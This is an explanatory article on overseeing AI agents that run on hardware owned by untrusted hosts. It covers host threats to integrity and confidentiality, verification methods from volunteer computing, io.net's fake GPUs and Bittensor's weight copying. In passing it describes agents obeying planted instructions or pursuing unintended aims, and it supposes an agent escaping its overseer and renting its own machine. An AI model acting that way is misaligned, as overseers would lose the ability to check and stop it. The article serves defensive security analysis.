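# Running and overseeing AI agents on computers owned by untrusted third parties

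## What can the owner of the machine do to an agent that runs on it?

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. The computer it runs on very often belongs to someone other than the people responsible for the agent. A company that builds agents may rent machines from a large cloud provider, a competitor with spare capacity, or strangers who take payment in cryptocurrency. The people responsible for the agent want protection from the machine's owner because trained models are expensive, agents often hold passwords and spend money, and the machine may be their only way to see what the agent does. Much of computer security deals with the opposite situation, in which the owner of a machine wants protection from a program that a stranger wrote.

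The host is whoever owns or physically controls the machine the agent runs on. The overseer is the person or organisation responsible for the agent, who wants to be able to check, limit and stop it. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it inputs, carries out its tool calls (its requests for actions) and keeps records.

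In each turn of the loop, the harness combines the overseer's instructions, the history so far and any new data into a single input. The machine computes an output from that input and the model's weights. If the output contains a request to run a command or fetch a web page, the harness carries out the request, logs it and adds the result to the next input. The model has no other source of information about the task or the outside world, so whoever controls the harness controls the information the agent acts on.

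These parts can run on different machines. A firm may keep the harness on its own server and rent only inference. The host then sees every input and output, but the passwords for the agent's tools can stay on the firm's server. Or the harness may run on a rented machine and call a model in the developer's data centre, so the host never holds the weights. The overseer is most exposed when everything runs on the host's machine.

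Attempts to reduce that exposure often use two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Both give limited protection against the host. A host can show that the weights on its disk have the right hash and still load a different file to answer the next request. If the signing key is in the machine's memory, the host can also copy it and sign any message.

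### What the host controls

Encryption protects data on a disk and in transit across a network. But an ordinary processor computes on plain data, so the machine has to decrypt weights, prompts and keys before using them, which leaves them readable in memory. On a rented virtual machine, the host also runs the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the customer's operating system that can pause, inspect and copy the virtual machine without leaving a trace inside it. A customer who rents whole physical machines avoids the hypervisor, but the owner still controls the building, the power supply and the network cables.

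By default, then, a host can do all of the following.

- Read memory. This exposes the overseer's instructions, any customer documents the agent is working on, and the agent's intermediate reasoning.
- Copy weights and keys. The originals stay where they were, so the overseer has nothing to notice. With the weights, the host can run the model elsewhere for as long as it likes; with the keys, it can log in, sign and pay as if it were the agent.
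- Change inputs or outputs. The host can delete one of the overseer's instructions, add a sentence to a web page that the agent fetches, or alter a figure in an answer on its way out.
- Swap the model. The host can serve a smaller, cheaper or altered model under the name of the one the customer paid for.
- Replay or fork a run. The host can save the complete state of the machine, let the agent carry on, and later restore the saved state so that the agent goes through the same hour again. It can also start two copies from one saved state and feed them different inputs. The restored memory contains no trace of any of this, and an approval that the overseer meant for one payment may end up serving for two.
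- Falsify records. Logs on the host's disk are files like any others, and the host can edit them, drop entries or write a plausible history of events that never took place.
- Withhold service, by cutting the power, the network connection or the account.

A technician with access to the racks, an intruder who has taken over the host's management software, or an authority that can compel the host to cooperate may have some or all of the host's powers, even if the hosting company itself is honest. Trusted execution environments, which are processor features meant to keep a program private and unaltered even from the machine's owner, are designed to remove several of these powers. Without something similar, only the host's own restraint and the overseer's outside checks limit how these powers are used.

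### Four guarantees

An overseer may want four different things from a machine that it does not own.

Integrity is the guarantee that the agreed program ran on the agreed inputs and that nobody altered its output. Confidentiality is the guarantee that the host cannot read the weights, data or keys in use. Truthful observation is the guarantee that the logs, reports and alarms the overseer sees match what the agent did. The power to stop is the guarantee that the agent halts when the overseer orders it to and that no copy keeps running elsewhere.

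These properties are worth distinguishing because a host can preserve one while violating another. It can compute every answer correctly but read them all, which preserves integrity but not confidentiality. It can run the right program and delete half the log, or substitute a cheaper model and keep an accurate record of what that model wrote. A host that has copied the weights and the harness can acknowledge the overseer's order to stop, shut down the official copy and start another.

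Integrity and confidentiality failures also differ in what an overseer can do afterward. If an overseer discovers that a host falsified a result, it can run the job again elsewhere, which takes extra time and money, although it cannot reverse emails or payments the agent has already sent. But once a host has copied a model's weights, nobody can undo the leak. Checks made after the fact therefore help a lot with integrity but very little with confidentiality, which has to be protected in advance.

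None of the four covers availability, the assurance that the machine will stay on. No technique can force an owner to keep supplying electricity, so the usual remedy is to add a host from a second supplier. However, each additional host is another place where somebody could copy the weights.

### Three threats

How much an overseer needs to fear from the list of powers depends on who might use them, and why.

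Some hosts cheat to save money. They collect the fee but skip computations, make up results or run a cheaper model. Such a host has no interest in the content of the job and wants to keep the customer, so the risk of losing money can deter it. Suppose that cheating saves the host *s* per job, that the overseer checks a random fraction *p* of jobs, and that a host caught cheating loses *L* in deposits and future income. Cheating becomes unprofitable once *pL* exceeds *s*. If the host saves one dollar per job and stands to lose a thousand, checking slightly more than one job in a thousand is enough, provided that the check is reliable and the host cannot guess which jobs will be checked. Both conditions are harder to meet than they look, and *L* is much smaller for a host that can return under a new name after being caught.

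A hostile host may want the weights, a customer's secrets, or a particular wrong answer at an important moment, and it will spend money to get them. Random checks do little against such a host, because it can run ten thousand jobs correctly and alter only one. If it only wants a copy of the weights, it can run every job correctly, since copying doesn't change the output. The thousand dollars in the example above is negligible to an adversary who values the prize at a billion.

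An agent may misbehave even on an honest host. It may misread its task, obey malicious instructions planted in a document, or pursue aims its developers never intended. A host that can read the agent's memory and cut the power can also notice such misbehavior and stop it. Measures that shut the host out to protect confidentiality remove this oversight, so an overseer must decide whether the host or the agent is the more serious threat in each case.

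The threats can also combine. If an agent escaped its overseer and paid for its own machine, the machine's owner would have no obligations to the overseer and might not know the overseer exists.

### Who the hosts are

The large cloud companies are at one end of the range. They have known addresses, audited facilities, enforceable contracts and many other customers who would leave after a scandal. The leading AI developers depend on them heavily. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other providers own the data centres and chips that run its Claude models.

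A host may also be a competitor, and this category overlaps with the previous one. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and develops the rival Gemini models. Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, put Google's payments at about $920 million a month. A competitor has an obvious motive to look at what its customer is running, but the customer can easily find and sue it.

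Some marketplaces let anyone with a suitable machine rent it out for cryptocurrency. The customer may know only the host's account number. Volunteers who lend their home computers to scientific projects are often just as anonymous, and because they aren't paid, the project has no fee to withhold from them.

The powers listed above are nearly the same for every host in this range. Amazon can read the memory of the machines in its data centres, and a stranger can read the memory of their own gaming computer. Hosts differ in their motives, in what they stand to lose, and in whether the overseer could find them and take them to court.

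### Anthropic at Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent a competitor's data centre. It said it would use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to serve subscribers to its Claude Pro and Claude Max plans. It put that capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Musk's AI company xAI, which has since merged into SpaceX, built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train its own model, Grok.

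The arrangement soon grew. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it filed in June before going public, described agreements covering about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and a second site, Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its own Grok-5. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. After the first three months, either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX said the structure left it free to reallocate the capacity to its own projects later, and that the customer would keep ownership of its content, models and data.

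That last provision protects confidentiality only in the legal sense. Ownership gives Anthropic grounds to sue if somebody copies its weights, but it doesn't prevent the copying. The weights have to be in the machines' memory whenever Anthropic uses these GPUs to train models or serve them to customers. Anthropic did not describe its technical protection for the weights on these machines in its announcement, but the announcement was about usage limits, and Anthropic may well have some.

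Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take back the computing power if Anthropic's models acted in ways "that harm humanity". Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* the day after the announcement. He remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and called this a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic. The legal standing of Musk's claim is uncertain. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the formal press release did not include the condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

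It may not matter much whether it did, because the June terms let SpaceX leave without a reason on 90 days' notice once the initial period had passed. Musk later said that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. In a letter to the US securities regulator on 1 June, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), SpaceX argued that if the agreements ended, it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

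The parties have since lengthened the commitment. Cape Fear Advisors, an analyst newsletter, compared the June prospectus with the one Anthropic filed in October, which says Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. Neither side can now give notice until non-cancelable periods end, in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. The 90-day clause applies after that. This gives Anthropic several months of contractual certainty, but the contract governs only what SpaceX may lawfully do, and an owner can still physically switch off a data centre in minutes and argue about damages afterwards.

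The agreements show that SpaceX has a host's powers over machines that Anthropic uses, but nothing in them suggests that SpaceX has read, copied or altered anything. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reported in July that Musk had said he would not sabotage Anthropic. SpaceX's financial dependence on Anthropic is probably better reassurance than his word. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so SpaceX could lose a great deal if a breach were discovered. That protects Anthropic well against cheating for small savings, but less well against Musk changing his mind. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, one of the investors whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk's history of reversing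 himself.

Anthropic has sources of computing capacity other than SpaceX. When it announced the Colossus 1 deal, it also listed agreements with Amazon (up to 5 gigawatts), with Google and Broadcom (5 gigawatts, starting in 2027) and with Microsoft and NVIDIA ($30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud). Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that he expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Such plans would help if a host withheld service, but not if it kept the machines running and secretly copied the weights.

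## How did volunteer computing check results from strangers?

SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, used volunteers' home computers to search radio telescope recordings for signals from extraterrestrial intelligence. Unlike SpaceX, which has a contract with Anthropic and a large income to lose, the volunteers had no contract and no income at stake. The project's team cut the recordings into pieces, each covering 107 seconds and a narrow band of frequencies, and sent them to volunteers over the internet. A program on each volunteer's computer looked for unusual signals and sent back a list of any it found. The project started in May 1999 and had about a million active participants at its peak, according to the team's own account, *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025).

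Korpela and colleagues mention several reasons volunteers returned wrong results, including overheated processors, bugs in particular versions of the program, and hacking by volunteers who wanted credit for jobs they had not done. Credit had no cash value, but public leader boards ranked people and teams by it, and some volunteers bought powerful computers just to run SETI@home. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008), a Brown University technical report, describes two cases drawn from earlier accounts. In one, a user wrote an "optimized" version of the program that returned normal-looking results the official program could not reproduce. In the other, somebody released a modified version that did no computation and returned made-up results.

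The team benefited from modified programs, so it could not simply ban them. Volunteers wrote faster versions for particular processors and graphics chips, and the team later adopted many of these as official. The team therefore had to judge the results, whatever program had produced them.

### Replication in BOINC

In 2005 the team moved SETI@home to BOINC, a general platform for volunteer computing that a Berkeley group under David Anderson had been developing since 2002. Other projects also use BOINC, including Einstein@Home, which looks for pulsars. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), BOINC's basic design principle is that everything except the project's own servers is unreliable, "even maliciously so".

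BOINC's main defence is replication, which means giving the same job to several computers and comparing the results. In the process Anderson (2019) describes in *BOINC*, the server sends each job to two computers belonging to different volunteers. If the results agree, the server accepts one of them and grants both volunteers credit. If they disagree, or if one computer crashes or misses its deadline, the server sends out another copy. It continues until it has a set number of consistent results (a quorum) or the job reaches a limit on copies and fails. Repeating a calculation does no harm, but an agent that repeated a job might send the same payment twice.

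A faked result normally earns nothing, because it doesn't match the honest one. But some jobs have predictable answers. Most of the numbers that a prime-hunting project tests are not prime, so a host could answer "not prime" every time without doing any work and nearly always match the other host's result. To prevent this, a project can make its program output extra numbers that a host cannot guess because they depend on intermediate steps of the calculation.

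The server also needs a rule for deciding whether two results agree. Processors and mathematical libraries round the last digits differently, and these differences build up over a long calculation, so two computers that both run it correctly may return slightly different results. BOINC therefore lets each project write its own comparison function with tolerances. SETI@home treated two reports as the same if their frequencies differed by at most 0.1 hertz and quantities such as power by at most 1%. A false value within the tolerance would also pass, but a 1% error in a signal's power matters little in a search of the sky.

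Tolerances do not work for many physical simulations, in which a tiny rounding difference early on can produce a completely different final state. (Language models have a related problem, since the same model can give different outputs for the same input on different machines.) For these simulations, BOINC has an option called homogeneous redundancy. The server sorts computers into classes whose members compute identical results. The classes can be coarse, based on operating system and processor maker, or finer, based on processor model as well. After sending the first copy of a job to one computer, the server sends further copies only to computers in the same class. A project can also require every copy to run the same version of the program, because versions for graphics chips and ordinary processors may both give valid results that do not match. These restrictions leave fewer machines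 that can take the second copy, and in a small class one person is more likely to own both machines running the job.

Basic replication loses at least half of the useful computing power. To recover most of it, BOINC uses adaptive replication. For each combination of a host and a program version, the server keeps a count *N* of consecutive results confirmed by replication. Until *N* passes a threshold, the server replicates every job for that host. After that, it replicates only some jobs, with a probability that approaches zero as *N* increases. The server counts each version separately because a computer may be reliable on its main processor but unreliable on its graphics chip. At SETI@home, a computer that failed a check lost its trusted status until it had returned a number of valid results. Korpela and colleagues report that adaptive replication cut the loss of computing power from 50%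 to a few percent.

Anderson writes that adaptive replication can keep the error rate low even when some volunteers are malicious. That is good enough for a project that can tolerate a few bad results among millions. But a malicious volunteer who wants to falsify one particular result only has to wait until the server has almost stopped checking their work.

MilkyWay@home, a BOINC project that models the Milky Way, used a stricter rule. *Adaptive validation* (Travis, 2010), a post by the project's administrator on its forum, announced that the server would check each host at a rate equal to its measured error rate, but never below 10%. The server would still check every result that improved one of the project's searches. Probably fewer than 5% of results did so once a search had settled down, so checking them all took little computing. Fakes among these results would also have done the most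 damage.

### The arithmetic of votes and spot checks

Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, calculated how much voting helps. Let *e* be the chance that any one host returns a wrong answer. Assume that hosts go wrong independently but that their wrong answers always match, which is the worst case for a vote. If three hosts do the job and the majority wins, the vote fails when exactly two hosts are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

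3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

With *e* at 10%, this is 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%. BOINC gets the same error rate with less computation by sending the third copy only when the first two results disagree. They disagree 18% of the time, so the average job needs 2.18 copies instead of three.

Voting works best when hosts are already reliable. If *e* is 1%, a two-out-of-three vote cuts the error rate to about 0.03%. If *e* is 20%, the vote still fails more than 10% of the time, and even requiring six matching results leaves the error rate above 1%. Voting also at least doubles the work, even when a project needs only a small reduction in errors.

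Sarmenta proposed spot checks as a cheaper alternative. From time to time the server gives a host a job whose answer it already knows or will verify afterwards. The host cannot tell which jobs these are. If it fails one, the server discards all the results it has sent in that batch of work and bars it from sending more. Suppose the host corrupts a random share *s* of its *n* jobs, and the server checks a random share *q*. On any one job, the chance that the host cheats and the server checks is *qs*. The host therefore gets through all its jobs uncaught with probability

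(1 − *qs*)^*n*

If a server checks 10% of jobs and a host corrupts 10% of its 100 jobs, the host goes undetected with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the host corrupts half of its jobs, the probability falls to 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

A saboteur who understands this will corrupt only a few results. In the example, the most damaging rate is close to 10%, because a host that corrupts more results is caught too often and one that corrupts fewer does too little harm. Under Sarmenta's formula, fewer than 1% of accepted results are wrong even if a fifth of all hosts are saboteurs working at that rate. The checks add about 11% to the work. By comparison, if the same fifth of hosts corrupted every result, a vote requiring six matching results would take seven and a half copies of each job on average and leave an error rate of about 1.2%.

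He then combined the two methods. The server uses the spot checks a host has passed to estimate the probability that its next result is right, and accepts a result once its probability reaches a target. If at most a fifth of hosts are bad and barred hosts can return under new names, he rates a result at 80% when it comes from a new host, 96.7% when the host has passed six checks, and 99.9% when it has passed 200. A project with a target of 99.9% would accept a result from the host with 200 passed checks alone, but would need matching copies of results from the other two. In his simulations, the combination gave error rates several orders of magnitude lower than plain voting for the same slowdown.

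A project can also reduce the number of copies of each job that voting requires without keeping any record of how hosts have behaved. In *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation*, Brun, Edwards and colleagues proposed iterative redundancy, in which the server keeps sending out copies until one answer leads the other by a fixed margin. They proved that only the lead matters on a yes-or-no question, so a vote of 106 to 100 deserves the same confidence as a vote of 6 to 0. If each host is right 70% of the time, a lead of four gives about 97% reliability. That takes 9.4 copies of each job on average, whereas an ordinary majority vote needs 19 for the same reliability.

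Brun and colleagues tested iterative redundancy in simulations and on a modified BOINC system running on 200 machines of PlanetLab, a research network. They made the machines return wrong answers 30% of the time, and the network's own failures lowered reliability further, to between 64% and 67%. In both settings, iterative redundancy gave the most reliable results for a given amount of work. Ordinary voting used 1.6 to 2.8 times as many resources, depending on how reliable the hosts were. But iterative redundancy took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long to return an answer in the simulations, because the server has to wait for one round of results before determining whether to send out another. The delay matters little to volunteer projects, which always have other jobs waiting.

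### Collusion and false identities

The 2.8% figure and the savings from iterative redundancy both depend on hosts returning wrong results independently of one another. Hosts that work together can compare their jobs, return the same false answer when two of them hold both copies of a job, and compute honestly the rest of the time, so the server never detects a disagreement. Szajda, Lawson and Owen write in *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations* that anyone who controls both copies of a job "can cheat with impunity".

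The colluders may be a single party posing as many independent participants, which is called a Sybil attack. BOINC does not send two copies of a job to the same volunteer, but it identifies volunteers by account, and one person can open many accounts. Szajda and colleagues noted that SETI@home had issued more than 5,000 new user names on some days, and estimated that a dedicated individual could obtain hundreds.

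They also calculated how many participants a cheat needs to control to expect to receive both copies of at least one job. Suppose a project sends out each of its *N* jobs twice, and the cheat controls a share *g* of the participants. The chance of receiving both copies of a given job is about *g*², so the expected number of such jobs is *g*²*N*, which reaches one when *g* is 1/√*N*. For a project with a million jobs, that share is 0.1%, which would be about 140 of the roughly 140,000 computers active in SETI@home in 2020.

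False identities also weaken spot checks. Sarmenta's low error rates depended on the server barring any host it caught, and he pointed out that anyone could sign up again with a free email address. If saboteurs make up a share *g* of the hosts, the server checks a share *q* of the jobs, and each saboteur changes its name after *l* jobs, his upper limit on the error rate is approximately *g*/(*ql*). With a fifth of hosts bad, a tenth of jobs checked and a new name every 50 jobs, the limit is 4%, and running the project for longer does not reduce it. A saboteur who does one job under each name makes spot checks practically useless. He suggested making newcomers wait to join, which would slow saboteurs down but also waste honest volunteers' time.

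Szajda and colleagues tried to keep colluders guessing. In their scheme, the server varies the number of copies from job to job, so that someone who holds two copies cannot know whether an honest host has a third. For a million jobs and a 75% chance of catching a cheat, the server sends out about 462,000 jobs once, 320,000 twice, 148,000 three times, and so on in shrinking numbers. They chose the proportions so that the chance of detection is the same whether the cheat holds one copy of a job or several. If α is that chance, the average number of copies per job is

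ln(1/(1 − α)) / α

At 75% this comes to 1.848 copies per job, fewer than the two used in ordinary replication, but above roughly 80% the scheme needs more than two. The server must also compute a few answers itself, typically two in a project of this size, to cover the jobs with the most copies.

Detection gets harder only slowly as the cheat's share of the copies grows. If the cheat holds a tenth of all copies, the 75% falls to about 71%. The scheme's main weakness is that it catches cheats but doesn't guarantee individual results. Nearly half the jobs go out only once, so there is no second answer to check against. The scheme suits a project that can punish the people it catches and can tolerate some errors.

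*Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, an earlier paper by Szajda, Lawson and Owen, extended another method, which hides known answers inside ordinary jobs. For example, in a search for the shortest route between many cities, the server first gives each of a small fraction of the jobs to two hosts. It then plants the best routes they find in the remaining jobs, where a host that skips the work will miss them. They calculated that duplicating 2% of the jobs makes it virtually certain that the server will find at least 100 of the 10,000 best routes.

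If both hosts in a pair collude, the server cannot detect it until honest hosts return results that conflict with the pair's, and it must then work out which hosts returned false results. The method therefore depends on colluders being a small share of the hosts. Szajda and colleagues accept that if a large proportion of hosts are adversaries, no strategy of this kind is safe and the project would have to recompute the results itself.

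Methods that settle disagreements by majority vote need at least an honest majority of hosts. Without one, running extra copies of a task makes the result less reliable. If only 40% of hosts are honest and the others all give the same wrong answer, an answer that leads by four votes is right just 16% of the time. In an open network where accounts are free, a project can't tell whether most of its hosts are honest, because it doesn't know how many people are behind the accounts.

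### Rewards and fines

The Brown University report took a different approach and asked when cheating stops paying. Let *r* be the reward for a job, *f* the fine for a wrong result, and *p* the probability of catching a host that cheats. In the best case for the cheat, who spends nothing on computation, the average gain per job is *r*(1 − *p*) − *fp*. This is zero or less when

*f*/*r* ≥ (1 − *p*)/*p*

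If the project catches half of all cheating, the fine only has to equal the reward. If it catches 10%, the fine must be nine times the reward, and if it catches 1%, the fine must be 99 times the reward.

The Brown condition is a stricter version of the rule that cheating is unprofitable once *pL* exceeds what the host saves. A host that is caught loses the reward and pays the fine, so *L* is *r* + *f*, and the condition requires *pL* to be at least *r*. No host would work for less than its costs, so *r* is at least as large as the saving. The project can therefore set the fine without knowing a particular host's electricity or hardware costs.

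Lucky guesses make *p* smaller than it seems. If a lazy host can guess the right answer nine times out of ten and the project checks a tenth of the results, the project catches the host on only 1% of jobs and needs the 99-fold fine. Belenkiy and colleagues recommend that hosts send a hash of all the intermediate steps with the answer. A host that skipped the steps cannot produce the hash, so a guess no longer passes a check, and the fine can drop to nine times the reward.

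The project can also give the same job to several hosts and recompute it only if they disagree. A false result then gets through only if every host that received the job is colluding. If colluders make up 10% of hosts and each job goes to three of them, that happens in at most 0.1% of cases. A majority vote would raise that limit to 2.8%, because two colluders can outvote an honest host. But colluders can also disagree on purpose to make the project waste its own computing power. And if the other hosts are all lazy in the same way, a host does best by being lazy too. The report proposes breaking up such arrangements by paying a bounty to any host whose correct answer exposes another's wrong one.

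This scheme assumes that the project can collect the fine. In the Brown model, the project never gives a job to a host whose balance is too small to cover the penalty, and the report suggests that hosts could put up the money as a deposit. BOINC had no equivalent. Its credit gave volunteers only status, and a volunteer with a new account had no credit to lose. Deposits would also make false identities expensive, since each identity would need its own deposit. But they would keep out honest people too, because few volunteers would risk a fine of 99 times their pay when a faulty memory chip in their home computer could cause a wrong result.

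In the model, even a hostile host has to do enough honest work to pay its fines, which limits the harm it can do. Belenkiy and colleagues calculate that, with two hosts per job and a fine of up to 25 times the reward, the project would accept at most 10% false results even if three quarters of its hosts were malicious. An attacker with outside money could top up the deposit instead of earning it, and would then be limited only by how much the false results were worth to it.

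### Confidentiality

Replication, spot checks and fines all protect integrity, but none of them stops a host from reading the job. Replication makes a leak more likely because it shows the job to more hosts. If each host has an independent 5% chance of leaking what it sees, the risk of a leak is 5% with one host, about 10% with two, and about 14% with three. With nine copies, roughly the number iterative redundancy needed in the example above, the risk is 37%.

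SETI@home could ignore this because its jobs were recordings of radio noise and its source code was public. An agent's work usually involves far more information that must be kept secret. Anderson suggested that BOINC projects using trusted execution environments might not need to validate results at all, and could take on work with sensitive data, such as commercial drug discovery or medical research on patient records.

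## How have paid hosts cheated, and how were they caught?

Paid hosts can make money by cheating, whereas volunteers who cheated SETI@home gained little more than a higher place on a leader board. Some paid hosts work for token-incentivized networks, compute markets that issue a cryptocurrency and pay hosts in it. Others are companies that charge for access to a named AI model and save money if they run a cheaper one. Documented cases include fake hardware, copied test scores and models sold under the wrong name.

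### GPUs that did not exist

io.net runs a marketplace where people with spare GPUs can rent them out to AI developers. In April 2024 it was about to launch its own token, and suppliers hoped for an airdrop, a free handout of tokens to early participants. Because suppliers expected rewards for the GPUs they connected, they could gain by appearing to have more of them.

Ahmad Shadid, then io.net's chief executive, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in a sudden spike, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. He called it a Sybil attack by users who wanted future rewards. The figure comes from the company and counts attempts to connect, so it doesn't show how many fake machines the network accepted or paid.

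Outsiders grew suspicious because io.net's GPU counts were inconsistent. On 27 April Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, posted four different counts of the network's GPUs, which Chainspot reproduced. The largest was about 74 times the smallest. He found 7,648 GPUs when he tried to rent them and 11,107 when he counted the entries on io.net's public explorer by hand. He also listed totals of 69,415 and 564,306, neither of which he could explain.

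Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that io.net ran tests and counted 120,000 verified machines, then found that cheats had gamed that number too and settled on about 12,000. That is roughly 2% of the highest total Shkreli listed, but fraud may not explain the whole difference. The final number covered only GPUs that were real, active and able to work together in a cluster, which is a stricter test than being connected. Some of the fakes existed only on the explorer, where somebody had used leaked user IDs to display them. Shadid also said that supply might be low for a while because genuine partners were still rejoining the network.

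io.net had already found a simple way to expose fake machines. IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, which has notes from a question-and-answer session held weeks before the late-April dispute, describes how the team sent heavy jobs to suspected fakes. With no processor behind them they could not finish, and the team banned them. This is a spot check in its most basic form. It shows that some hardware did the job, but it can't show that a hundred claimed machines are a hundred separate machines unless all of them have to work at the same time.

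Later in 2024 the company announced stricter hardware tests, identity checks for business suppliers, and deposits that suppliers would lose if caught cheating. It also promised to publish hardware data hourly and to reward people who found fraud in it. The deposits and rewards resemble the fines and bounties that Belenkiy and colleagues had proposed for volunteer computing.

io.net's executives admitted mistakes at the time but defended the business. Shadid called the attack a "painful lesson" and said it would not delay the token. The chief strategy officer, known as Hushky, told critics the network was still serving tens of thousands of compute hours a month and suggested that Shkreli had a personal motive for his criticism.

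The network's current capacity is unclear. Own Your Mind, a rating site, reports 327,000 registered GPUs, but only about 6,720 are verified and active on a given day. CoinClear, a similar site, estimates 20,000 to 40,000 verified, working GPUs. Neither number deserves much confidence, because both sites are unsigned and they may be counting different things.

Fake GPUs of this kind pose limited danger to a customer's job, because a machine that doesn't exist returns no answer and the customer notices at once. Instead, they threatened honest suppliers, who would have had to share the rewards with fake machines, and anyone who trusted the published capacity.

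A network can also pay real machines for useless work without anybody breaking a rule. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) describes a study of Pearl, a cryptocurrency whose miners earn coins by multiplying matrices, the basic operation in AI. Pearl's software does not check that the matrices come from a real AI workload, and according to the study the miners' GPUs were multiplying random ones. To avoid this, a network has to pay somebody to judge whether the work is useful.

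### Scores that validators copied

Bittensor does pay for such judgments. It is a group of markets called subnets that share one blockchain and one token, TAO. Each subnet provides one service, such as answering prompts, translating text or storing files, and its creator sets the rules. Hosts called miners perform the service, and validators send them requests and score the results. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, which is the TAO that it or its backers have locked up.

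Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe how the network turned scores into payments during the period they studied. Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, it ran a procedure called Yuma Consensus:

1. Each validator divides a total of 100% among the miners.
2. For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. That score becomes the miner's ceiling.
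3. The software cuts any score above the ceiling down to the ceiling.
4. It adds up the remaining scores, weighted by stake, and divides the miners' pay in proportion to the totals.
5. It pays each validator according to its stake and to how well its scores, after the cuts, match the miners that earned the most. It averages this over time, so a validator benefits from staying near the consensus.

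Miners received 41% of the new tokens, validators and their backers another 41%, and the subnet's creator 18%.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 6%, 5% and 9%. Validators with 65% of the stake gave at least 6%, but only the one with 25% gave more, so the ceiling is 6%. The software cuts the 9% score to 6%, and the miner's total is 0.4 × 6 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.65%.

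The ceiling prevents a minority from inflating a friend's score. Weighting by stake also deals with the false identities that troubled volunteer computing, because a validator gains no votes by splitting its stake among a hundred accounts. But the procedure measures only how far validators agree with one another, not whether their scores are correct, and a validator can agree with the others without testing anything.

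Copying takes less work than honest validation, because testing miners requires computing power and skilled staff, while anyone could read the scores on the blockchain. Copying can also earn more. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the organisation that develops the network, proves that, under simplifying assumptions, a validator earns the most in a single round by reporting exactly the consensus scores. Honest validators miss the consensus slightly because they send different tests and judge the answers differently. A copier that takes the stake-weighted median of everybody's published scores will usually come closer. In Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide updated in August 2026, the network's developers acknowledge that many large copiers did this and earned more per token staked than honest validators.

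Higher returns also attract backers, whose stake gives the copier more influence over the scores. The copier takes a commission on their earnings, which was 18% by default when Opentensor wrote. In the worst case the guide describes, most validators copy and a few honest ones evaluate for everyone. A customer who relies on the scores would then believe that many independent parties had checked a host when very few had.

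Public scores showed the general pattern of copying, but it was harder to prove that a particular validator had copied. Opentensor gives the example of two validators whose scores rise and fall in turn, so that each looks like a delayed copy of the other. An honest validator with a slow connection also seems to lag behind its peers, and two honest validators may agree without copying. Opentensor therefore tried to make copying unprofitable instead of identifying copiers.

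### Sealed scores

Its method, commit-reveal, works like a sealed bid. A validator first publishes a hash of its scores combined with a random number. After a set delay, it publishes the scores and the number, and the blockchain software checks that they match the hash. In between, the validator cannot change its scores and nobody else can read them. Without the random number, identical scores would produce identical hashes, and a copier could recognise a hash it had seen before. In the current version, validators encrypt their scores with a time lock that opens automatically after the delay, which also leaves copiers with only old scores.

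Opentensor tested the idea in a simulation based on about two days of past data from 30 subnets. It added an artificial validator with 5% of the stake that always reported the latest consensus it could see, and compared this copier's earnings per token with those of the median validator. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier below the median. Five needed a delay of 72 minutes, while others needed up to 23 hours. In the other 10, the copier stayed at or above the median at every delay tested, up to about a day.

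Falling below the median is also a weak test of whether a delay deters copying. A copier that gave up validating could lend its stake to an honest validator and keep 82% of the earnings after commission. Copying therefore remains worthwhile until it earns less than 82% of what the median validator does, and no delay brought it that low in any of the 30 subnets. On several subnets, a copier still earned 95% of the median with a long delay. The comparison also leaves out the money that copiers save by not testing miners. Longer delays harm new miners, who wait longer for recognition and may lose their place in the subnet before they get it.

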